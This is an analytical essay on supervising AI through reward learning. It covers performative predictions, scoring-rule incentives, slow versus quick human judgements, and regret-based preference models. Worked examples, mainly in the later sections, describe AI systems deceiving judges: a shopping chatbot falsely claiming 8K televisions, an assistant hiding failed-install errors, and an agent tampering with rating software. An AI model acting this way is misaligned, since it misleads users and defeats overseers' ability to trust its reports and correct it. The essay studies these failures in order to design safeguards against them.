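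Different questions about the same action can have very different right answers that don't contradict each other. Suppose an experiment's shielding has a 5% chance of failing. The judge is in a hurry, likes the physics and gives the run 0.9. If she had a week to study it, she would give it 0.3, because a failure would close the site for years. She would prefer a run at half power, which would yield nearly as much data at almost no risk. The right answers are then "5%" for the chance of failure, "0.9" for the reward she gives, "0.3" for the reward she would give after a week of study, and "no" for whether the run is the best option.

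In Alfour's phrase "Action A yields reward R", R could be either 0.9 or 0.3. The comparison with half power is just as ambiguous. If "better" means a higher reward in the log, comparing two entries answers the question. If it means a better outcome, someone would have to run the same accelerator both ways from the same starting point. What people mean when they state such a preference is a separate question.

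### What a reward prediction leaves out

Christiano's stated reason for rejecting Alfour's reading is that rewards are hard to predict. The order of events in his design gives a better reason. The judge asks about the shielding because she doesn't yet know what reward to enter, and telling her that she will enter 0.9 doesn't help her decide whether she should.

A reward predictor is right if it forecasts the reward the judge will give, even when the judge is wrong. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Christiano called an evaluation good if it gives a low ranking to a clever plan for permanently disempowering humanity. But if the plan fools the judge, she will give it a high reward, and an accurate reward predictor will forecast that high reward.

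Alfour imagined an acting model that gets a high reward 95% of the time and a supervisor that can't tell which actions will get one. That supervisor could always predict a high reward and be right 95% of the time without identifying a single bad action. Even a perfect predictor would identify only the actions that the judge was going to mark down. That could save the judge time and warn developers that the acting model is about to do something she dislikes, but it can't catch an action that she would wrongly approve.

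A single number also leaves out the reasons behind it. A predicted reward of 0.3 could mean a small chance of disaster or a certainty of dull data. If the judge later decides that a shutdown matters less than she thought, she can still use the 5% chance of failure, but the predicted reward is out of date. She can also ask an engineer to check a claim about shielding, but she can check a predicted reward only against her own behaviour.

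### When the claim changes the reward

Because the judge consults the supervisor before she sets the reward, a claim about the reward can help to make itself true. Let *h* be the judge's own view of the action, *s* the value that the supervisor states, and *w* the weight she gives to that statement:

$$r = (1-w)h + ws$$

With *h* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.8, stating 0.9 produces a reward of 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8. The claim is 0.5 higher than the judge's own view, but it misses the actual reward by only 0.1. In general,

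$$r - s = (1-w)(h-s)$$

so the more she trusts the supervisor, the smaller its measured error. At *w* = 1 the error is always zero. "This action yields 0.9" is then correct, and "this action yields 0.1" would have been equally correct.

For any *w* below 1, the only claim with no error is *s* = *h*. A supervisor trained to predict the reward therefore does best by repeating the view the judge held before she asked. Much the same is true when she compares forecasts before the outcome is known.

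The incentive to reach even that answer is weak. With squared error, the claim of 0.9 has a loss of 0.25 if the judge ignores the supervisor and 0.01 if *w* = 0.8, so any other influence on training matters 25 times as much in the second case. Suppose judges slightly favour optimistic answers, which lowers the loss by 0.02*s* for a claim of *s*. If they ignore the supervisor's number when setting the reward, the claim with the lowest loss is 0.41. At *w* = 0.8, it is 0.65, and the reward becomes 0.60.

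Retraining the supervisor on the rewards that judges actually gave would correct an inflated claim only slowly. Starting from 0.9, the claims would fall to 0.80, 0.72 and 0.66, with each round removing a fifth of the remaining error. It would take eleven rounds to get within 0.05 of the judge's own view, and in the meantime the acting model would train on inflated rewards. At *w* = 1, retraining would not change the claims at all.

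### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two targets for training. A model is performatively stable if it best predicts the outcomes that follow from its own use, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each model is scored on the outcomes that its own use produces.

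Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50% and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, which makes the chance of heads 75% as well. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 83%, although the chance of heads is then only 77%. The forecaster accepts some inaccuracy because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

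This undermines the argument for proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated that assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Part of the expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the true chance *p*. The supervisor normally can't change *p*, but here it can shrink this term by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1.

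Suppose the judge only approves or rejects an action, and her chance of approving it follows the formula above, with *h* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.8. If the supervisor gives a 40% chance of approval, it is right, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it gives 0%, the chance falls to 8% and the score improves to 0.08. No answer scores better, so the rule meant to reward honesty trains the supervisor to persuade the judge to reject the action. The distortion is smaller when the supervisor has less influence. At *w* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.2, the best-scoring answer is 10%, which makes the true chance 18%.

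Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show how general this is. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Under fairly mild conditions, and excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most half the forecaster's influence, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

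Special scoring rules can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as a developer likes. But under these rules, accuracy matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

There may also be more than one honest answer. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match the forecast. The 10% and 90% forecasts get equally good Brier scores, although the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise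 describes predictors that influence events while making forecasts practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and questions whether such forecasts are valuable.

One remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then observe new outcomes and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to fixed points or close to them. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that any no-regret learning algorithm reaches a stable mixture of models, however people respond to the forecasts. Ordinary training on logged rewards treats the rewards as fixed. Reinforcement learning on the supervisor's score does not, because it also reinforces answers that scored well by changing the judge's mind. Neither method helps at *w* = 1, where every claim is already stable.

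Questions about an action's consequences mostly avoid the loop. The supervisor's answer may determine whether the judge turns on the machine, but it doesn't change what the machine does to the room once it is on. This seems to be the best argument for Christiano's choice of example. The argument does require the question to specify the action fully. If a warning about the shielding leads the judge to add ten centimetres of lead before turning on the machine, she is no longer taking the action she asked about.

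### Answers about actions that nobody takes

The judge can enter a reward for a run and then cancel the run, so someone can check a reward prediction whether or not the run goes ahead. But an answer about the shielding gets a score only if the run goes ahead, so the supervisor's answers influence which of its answers get checked.

Suppose the team is looking for a new particle, and the judge takes whichever action has the higher stated chance of finding it. The true chances are 50% at full power and 10% at low power. If the supervisor is honest, the judge runs at full power, and the supervisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the supervisor claims that full power has a 5% chance, the judge runs at low power, where the supervisor's honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09. The supervisor has improved its score by steering the judge to an action that fails 90% of the time, and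 its false claim goes untested because she never runs at full power.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, gives good incentives when the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest stated chance of success. The problem also affects decision markets, where traders bet on what would follow from each option. Bets on an option that nobody carries out are void, and *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that manipulating those bets therefore costs the trader nothing in the end.

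Chen and Kash, first in 2011 and then with colleagues in 2014, worked out a repair based on random choice. The judge gives every action some chance of being taken, and developers divide the score for the action she takes by the chance it had. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses such a rule. If $\phi_a$ is the chance of taking action *a*, and $S_a$ is the ordinary score for the forecast about it, the expected score is

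$$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_a]}{\phi_a} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[S_a]$$

The judge's chances of taking each action cancel, so the supervisor gains nothing by influencing them. Suppose the judge takes the better-looking action 95% of the time and the other 5%. An honest supervisor then has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Claiming 5% for full power gives a worse score, 0.54, because the judge sometimes runs at full power anyway and that result counts 20 times.

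Even in this mild example, random choice lowers the chance of finding the particle from 50% to 48%, because the judge sometimes takes the action that she knows is worse. It also makes the scores much noisier. With the low-power forecast, the variance per trial for an action that she takes 5% of the time is about 23 times what it would be if she always took it. If she takes the worse action less often, she is more likely to find the particle, but the scores become even noisier.

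The judge must also commit to the random choice before she hears the forecasts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a formal model in which the decision-maker fixes the rule in advance. A real judge who draws "full power" after reading that the shielding will fail has a strong reason to draw again, and if the supervisor has learned that she does this, the random choice no longer provides protection.

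According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the random rule gives strict incentives for honesty only if every action has some chance of being taken, but no chance is acceptable for an action that might kill people. Judges could restrict the random choice to actions that are safe to try, but then answers about dangerous actions would go unchecked, and the judges would rely partly on the supervisor's answers to decide which actions are dangerous.

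Other fixes don't require choosing actions at random. Oesterheld and colleagues summarise results by Othman and Sandholm, and by Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2020, as showing that the score must in some sense agree with what the decision-maker wants. If the supervisor scored a point whenever the chosen action succeeded, it would have no reason to steer her away from full power. But someone would have to measure how good the outcome was, which is part of what the judge was asking about. The supervisor would also be rewarded for results that only look good, as the acting model is, which would make it less useful as a check on that model.

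*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete. The judge uses the most favourable forecast for each action, and each forecaster is scored on how much better it did than its rivals. If one forecaster claims a 5% chance for full power and another says 50%, the judge runs at full power and the first forecaster loses. If a forecaster exaggerates the chance at low power, she runs at low power and that forecaster loses. A forecaster no longer gains by steering her towards a predictable action, because that makes the forecast easier for its rivals too. The method needs a second forecaster that knows about as much as the first, and it is unclear where one would come from when the supervisor shares a network with the acting model.

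In Christiano's design, the judge compares answers about both accepted and rejected actions. For rejected actions, her comparison is the only training signal, and no later result can show that she chose the wrong answer.

### The judge's verdict after long thought

A question about an action's reward would have a fixed answer if it were about the judge's considered verdict instead of the number she is about to enter. Arthur, the agent in Christiano's 2014 essay, relied on such a verdict from Hugh. Christiano's *Safe AI from question-answering*, on Arbital, describes a similar agent. It asks a question-answering system which of two decisions the user would think best after considering the situation "at great length", and takes the more probable one.

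In this definition, designers specify the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from examples. They also specify a simple environment in which this imagined user deliberates, possibly long enough to become smarter, develop new sciences or simulate a civilisation. At the end she gives each possible outcome a value and chooses between the two actions at random, so that the difference between their probabilities equals the difference between their values.

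Christiano proves that the agent is as good as its question-answering system allows. Suppose the user, after deliberating, would judge another AI's results to be better. The difference in results is the sum of the differences at each decision, so the other AI must, on average, choose better actions at the decisions it faces. Each decision is a question about the user's verdict, so the other AI's choices answer these questions more accurately than the agent's own system does. Any remaining fault must lie in how the user or her deliberation is defined.

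He then raises three objections to the definition:

- Nobody can run the deliberation, so nobody can test whether the definition is reasonable.
- The imagined user's experience would be nothing like ordinary life, and she might, for example, become convinced that she is in a simulation and behave erratically.
- Designers can't produce training data for the questions they care about, so they would depend on the system carrying over what it learned from other questions, which it may not do.

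He didn't think these difficulties were fatal, and expected that a failed system would probably just not work. But he took them as a reason to look for designs whose training problems resemble their real ones. The difficulties are more serious for a supervisor trained on comparisons, which needs a judge to say which of two answers is better. A judge can only guess when choosing between "after long thought you would give this 0.3" and "after long thought you would give this 0.7".

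In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that much less reflection may be enough. In his words, the judge needs to know "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more". Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People might eventually find out which one, but they don't need to in order to reward the right choice. If the AI's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A, a judge who has the same evidence and thinks for as long as the AI can will approve of choosing A. An AI that predicts her approval then makes the same choice as one that predicts where the diamond is.

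This replaces an endless deliberation with one that people could carry out, perhaps in a week of work with existing AI systems. The verdicts could then serve as training data. The equivalence fails if the judge lacks some of the AI's evidence. If she has seen only a label that points to box B, she will approve of B, and the AI will learn to choose it. Christiano called it a big open question whether limited reflection can leave people well enough informed. He also warned that an AI trained on human verdicts might produce actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as she looks at them, and a longer review would give such an action more time to influence her.

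### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Even a week per verdict is far too long when training needs thousands of examples. In 2018 the research organisation Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tested a way around this. They collected many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then trained a model to predict the slow ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of checking a politician's claim, where a slow judgement could take five hours of deliberation and research.

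Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). In one task, people gave the probability that a rough estimate was true, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They answered after 15 seconds and could revise their answer after another minute and again after three more. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true. They could use a search engine and had up to eight minutes in total.

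The researchers then hid some of the slow judgements and measured the squared error in predicting them. On the estimation task, always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.138. The best method reached 0.098 when trained on all the slow judgements outside the test set, and 0.112 when it had slow judgements for only 3% of the cases. Quick judgements therefore made up for much of the missing data. On the political task, the best errors were 0.123 and 0.127, against 0.137 for guessing 50%, so the models had learned little.

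Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious limitations. The extra minutes changed people's answers less than expected, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. One of the best methods used neither the text of the question nor the identity of the person. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they found it hard to train language models without overfitting. Overfitting is probably less of an obstacle now, because today's models start with far more knowledge of subjects such as whales and politicians. A new attempt would still need questions on which several hours of thought make a real difference to people's answers.

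People's considered judgements can be far from the truth. One of their baselines was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its error on the estimation task was 0.216, much worse than guessing 50%, because people were still unsure or wrong after thinking for four minutes. A supervisor trained to predict such judgements would reproduce people's doubts and mistakes.

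### What hurried comparisons reveal

In practice, developers mostly train on quick comparisons and hope that they reflect what judges would conclude with more time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses when that is justified. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the share of judges who choose the first answer. Xing replaces this gap with

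$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the judge would find after full deliberation. The multiplier β measures how much of that difference she notices, and η covers habits unrelated to it, such as favouring the answer on the left or the shorter one. Both can vary from one pair to the next.

A near-even split between judges can therefore have two causes. If two answers about the shielding differ in value by 0.1 and the judges notice everything, 52.5% of them will choose the better one. If the answers differ by 2 but the flaw is buried in a calculation, so that β is 0.05, 52.5% will again choose the better one. A standard reward model can't distinguish the two cases, and Xing expects near-even splits on safety questions to be especially likely to occur because judges missed a flaw.

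Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, the considered values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is a long technical answer that judges find hard to compare with anything. B and C have the same layout, so C's mistake is obvious beside B. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so Bradley-Terry scores put B first. The minimax equilibrium would choose A because it beats both. But if judges also dislike long answers enough to subtract 0.5 from A's log-odds, A loses both of its comparisons and neither method would choose it.

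Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. Xing proves that if habits can differ freely from pair to pair, the same choices are consistent with any set of values. Even with no such habits and a known β, the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/(βΔ)². With βΔ = 0.1, identifying the better answer 95% of the time takes at least 324 comparisons of a single pair, and halving the judges' attention quadruples that number.

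Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Scoring the 32 models left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, slightly more than the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would leave on average. No single set of scores fits the votes, which is better evidence of cycles than the three PaLM-judged summarisers provided. But the misfit is small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people and prompts, so disagreement could explain the misfit as well as inattention.

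A second dataset suggests that judges' response times could help. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times contained some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice contained almost none. Xing recommends that developers record response times. But the difference between the bars was visible, and a judge who never notices a flaw in a calculation may take as long as she would to choose between two equally good answers.

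A more direct check is to slowly review a sample of the pairs on which quick judges split almost evenly. If the slow verdicts also split evenly, the answers are probably close in value, but if they mostly agree, the quick judges were missing something. At Ought's figure of five hours per judgement, reviewing 100 pairs once each would take 500 hours, about a seventh of the time that contractors spent comparing answers for WebGPT.

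## What do people report when they compare two actions?

Even when a judge takes all the time she needs, it can be unclear what her preference is about. Each of the acting model's actions is part of a longer course of behaviour. When she prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, she may be thinking of what it achieved, where it ended, or how well the model chose its actions. These can lead to opposite verdicts, so training on her preferences requires assuming that she means one of them.

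Suppose an agent has to reach a goal 5 steps away and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The sum of the rewards over the whole task is the return. A judge watches two clips, each three steps long. One agent walks towards the goal and ends 2 steps from it, while the other walks away and ends 8 steps from it. Both have collected −3. Researchers call this sum over a clip the partial return, and a judge who cares only about partial return has no reason to prefer either agent.

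Most people would probably choose the agent that got closer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a very similar pair and suspect that their readers will prefer the agent that makes progress. To explain that choice, one has to count what comes after the clip. The value *V* of a position is the return that the best possible behaviour would collect from there, which is −2 for the first agent and −8 for the second. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When chance plays no part,

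$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

| | Walks towards the goal | Walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the end position | −2 | −8 |
| Regret | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 | −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6 |

Regret can also be calculated step by step. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it minus the value of the position before it, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2, because the step reduces the return by 1 and undoing it reduces the return by 1 more. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, so three steps away give a regret of 6.

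The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model predicts that judges will split evenly between the two clips if they compare partial returns, but that 99.75% will prefer the agent that walks towards the goal if they compare regret.

### What people preferred in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two predictions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first taught everyone the rules of a game in which a van drives across a grid of 100 squares. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 on most moves, depending on the road surface. After excluding people who misunderstood the game or were inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

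Guessing 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to giving the choice people made a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so the regret model did better but still predicted individual choices poorly. The researchers had made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find, which put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes people recognise the best behaviour. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is fairly direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards in the clip.

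These people knew exactly what everything in the game was worth, but a judge of the accelerator has to estimate how good the site's position will be after a run. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this by adding the judge's belief about future reward to the partial return. If she wrongly believes that the goal lies in the other direction, she will prefer the agent that walks away from it, even though she wants the same thing as everyone else. They show that an algorithm can still work out what she wants from these choices, whatever she believes. A supervisor could instead correct the belief before she chooses.

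### Good decisions and good luck

When chance is involved, a judge can compare either the decisions or their results. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that yields 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A judge who compares results and always prefers the higher reward will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. If she compares decisions, her choices do show this, because she prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, however the gamble turned out.

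The same difference could lead an acting model to take bad risks. Suppose a full-power run is worth 1 if the shielding holds and −30 if it fails, which happens 5% of the time, while a half-power run is always worth 0.8. A full-power run is then worth −0.55 on average. But a judge who compares the two after seeing the results will prefer full power 95% of the time, so its Bradley-Terry score will be 2.9 points higher. Counting wins between two forecasts has the same fault, and recording the margin of each comparison corrects it in both cases. A judge who knows the 5% figure and compares the decisions rather than the results will prefer half power every time.

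### Using an advantage as a reward

If judges report regret, the scores that training fits to their comparisons are approximate advantages. Many training methods mistakenly treat these scores as rewards and train an agent to maximise their sum. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake does no harm to the final behaviour if the advantages are exact. The best action in every position scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the sum still chooses the best actions.

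Learned scores are less safe, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine their overall level. Suppose every score in the example is 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 instead of 0, and a step away scores −0.5 instead of −2. Walking straight to the goal earns 7.5. But stepping away and back earns 1 and can be repeated indefinitely, so an agent that maximises its total score never arrives. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still goes straight to the goal, whatever constant is added to the scores.

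The researchers compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which method would do better by checking whether the best-scoring loop, a path that returns to its starting point, had a positive or negative total. An agent never finishes the task if a loop has a positive total, and if every loop is negative, the agent finishes even when it should carry on. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, with zero reward, brought the best score in each position closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

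Developers of language models mostly avoid this problem because they treat each response as a complete task and don't add up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues argue that this practice is hard to justify if the scores are rewards but makes sense if they are advantages, since the judge has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The same would apply to a judge who rewards the acting model for what she expects an action to lead to, because adding later rewards to hers would count those consequences twice.

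### Telling people what to compare

Developers could also try to change what judges report so that it fits the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one test, they showed people either each clip's partial return or its regret, without telling them to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, preferences shifted clearly towards the clips favoured by whichever number people saw. In practice, developers couldn't show these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

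Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret also worked, with ten people in each group. The researchers then taught new groups the same way but had them judge a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Lessons in partial return carried over there, but lessons in regret had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Lessons in regret also had less room to help, because untaught people already followed regret more closely than people taught partial return followed partial return.

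Changing the question takes much less effort. The standard wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved preferences slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, although each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, including the effects of luck, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

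Most of these changes also improved the reward functions that training produced. The exception was teaching people partial return in the original game, which made their preferences more consistent with the training method but made the learned reward function worse. So people need to follow the assumed rule, and the rule also has to make their choices informative. In the gamble above, choices based on results alone were uninformative.

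### Judging before the result

A judge can assess an action before its results are known or wait until afterwards. The argument for assessing it beforehand is that the acting model can otherwise gain from a bad action that makes later results look better. Suppose the model sets the threshold of a radiation alarm and then runs the accelerator. If it sets the threshold too high, the judge finds this slightly odd and takes 0.1 off the reward for that step. But no alarm sounds during the run, so she gives the run a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so the model gains 0.3 overall by setting the threshold too high.

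Suppose training credits each action only with its own reward, and the judge rewards the set-up before the run. The bad threshold then loses 0.1 and gains nothing. Both conditions matter, because rewarding the set-up after a silent run would restore the benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues, whose method combines the two conditions, prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. In their loan test, the recorded decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time, so a hidden signal about nationality would help a lot in matching the decision. To check for such a signal, they changed only the nationality on the applications. This greatly lowered the score of the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but hardly affected the agent trained with their method. The monitor that penalised mentions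 of nationality seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally made it reward such mentions, and the results were much the same.

An agent trained this way, like Arthur in Christiano's 2014 essay, can't learn a good strategy that its judge doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method for the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak to do great harm.

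They also rank ways of predicting an action's usefulness by safety. One of the safest is for the judge to predict it herself without seeing what the agent does next. Asking a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, is riskier. In the loan test, traders might notice the hidden signal, expect the summary to lead to a high score, and bet accordingly without telling anyone why.

A supervisor is a predictor of this kind. If it predicts that decisions based on a summary will always match the records, the judge may approve the summary for the wrong reason. The more accurately it forecasts measured results, the more her foresight resembles hindsight and gives the acting model the same incentive. She can reduce this risk by asking how the result will come about, and by asking about radiation levels instead of whether the alarm will sound.

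### Judging after the result

A judge who rates an action by the results she expects can be wrong about them, and a model can get higher ratings by misleading her. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot that could see every product's features, which customers could learn only by asking. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the televisions had it.

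Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens after the conversation and show this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. For example, a customer who bought a television learns whether it has 8K resolution. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

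Language models played the customers and gave the ratings during training. The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
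|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so training on comparisons made at that point would hardly have favored the honest one. But these customers had nobody else to ask about resolution, whereas a judge with a reliable supervisor could ask it.

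Farquhar and colleagues reply that such exaggeration is a fault within a single action. They prefer to address it by giving judges better help, because judging in hindsight allows faults that develop over several actions. The outcomes in the two experiments also measured different things. In the shop, the outcome showed whether customers got what they wanted, and the chatbot couldn't change a television's resolution. In the loan test, the outcome rewarded what the designers wanted to prevent. Hindsight works well when the outcome measures the right thing and the model can't interfere with the measurement.

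It is also the only way to learn about effects that nobody predicted, such as a magnet that starts to fail after three years. Developers could use it to train the supervisor but not directly to train the acting model. The judge would reward the acting model before the run, as Christiano usually imagined, and developers would later use the results to score the supervisor's forecasts. Some of the incentive would still reach the acting model through the supervisor. If the badly set alarm is the only measure of radiation, the supervisor will learn to predict quiet runs at that threshold, and the judge will see that prediction next time.

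### When the judge sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards when the judge can't see everything. In its main example, an AI assistant can try to install software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

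Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, an untouched system 0 and a failed installation −5, and an attempt succeeds 30% of the time. An attempt is worth −1.7 on average, so the assistant should leave the system alone. But the user thinks an empty log has only a 20% chance of hiding a failure, so she values it at −1. To her, an assistant that tries the installation and hides its failures therefore seems worth 1.1 on average, while one that does nothing seems worth −1. Training on her comparisons will favour the one that hides failures.

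Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant makes the judge overestimate its results. If a more suspicious user assumes that every empty log hides a failure, an assistant that does nothing appears to be worth −5. It can correct this by filling the log with proof that it touched nothing. Its apparent value then rises to −1, but its true value falls from 0 to −1 because the proof takes up her time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, the behaviour with the highest apparent value is either truly the best or has at least one of these two faults.

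Neither fault would occur if the judge knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but that is unrealistic. A training method could instead take her beliefs into account. If developers know that she thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, they can treat the value she gives the log as a weighted average of the values she gives an untouched system and a hidden failure. But the average alone doesn't determine those two values. She would value the log at −1 if an untouched system were worth 0 and a hidden failure −5, and also if both were worth −1. Here, assuming that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one would determine both values. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some situations, but in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad behaviour.

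They leave out cases where the AI tells people how its actions turned out. A judge who relies on a supervisor would be in much the same position as those people, because part of her evidence would be the supervisor's account.

### Asking about an action that nobody took

An acting model might also interfere with the judge's feedback, for example by altering the software that records it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove the benefit of doing so. The agent chooses an action to take and separately samples another action to ask about. The judge's approval of the second action then trains the agent.

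Suppose the acting model can either run the accelerator normally or alter the rating software during the run. The judge rates the first action at 0.5 and the second at 0.3, but the altered software adds 0.4 to any rating she enters.

| | Recorded rating for a normal run | Recorded rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran normally | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The model tampered | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the judge rates the action the model took, a normal run gets 0.5 and tampering gets 0.7, so the model learns to tamper. If she rates a separately chosen action, tampering raises the ratings of both options equally. A normal run then scores 0.2 more than tampering whether or not the model tampered, so the model learns to run normally.

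This result depends on choosing the two actions independently and on the tampering affecting every rating equally. Suppose the altered software records a 1 whenever the judge rates tampering, but leaves her other ratings unchanged. The normal action always gets 0.5, while tampering gets 1 if the model actually tampered and 0.3 if it didn't. Once the model tampers more than about 29% of the time, tampering has the higher average rating and training reinforces it. If tampering turns every rating into a 1, the ratings from those runs contain no information about which action is better.

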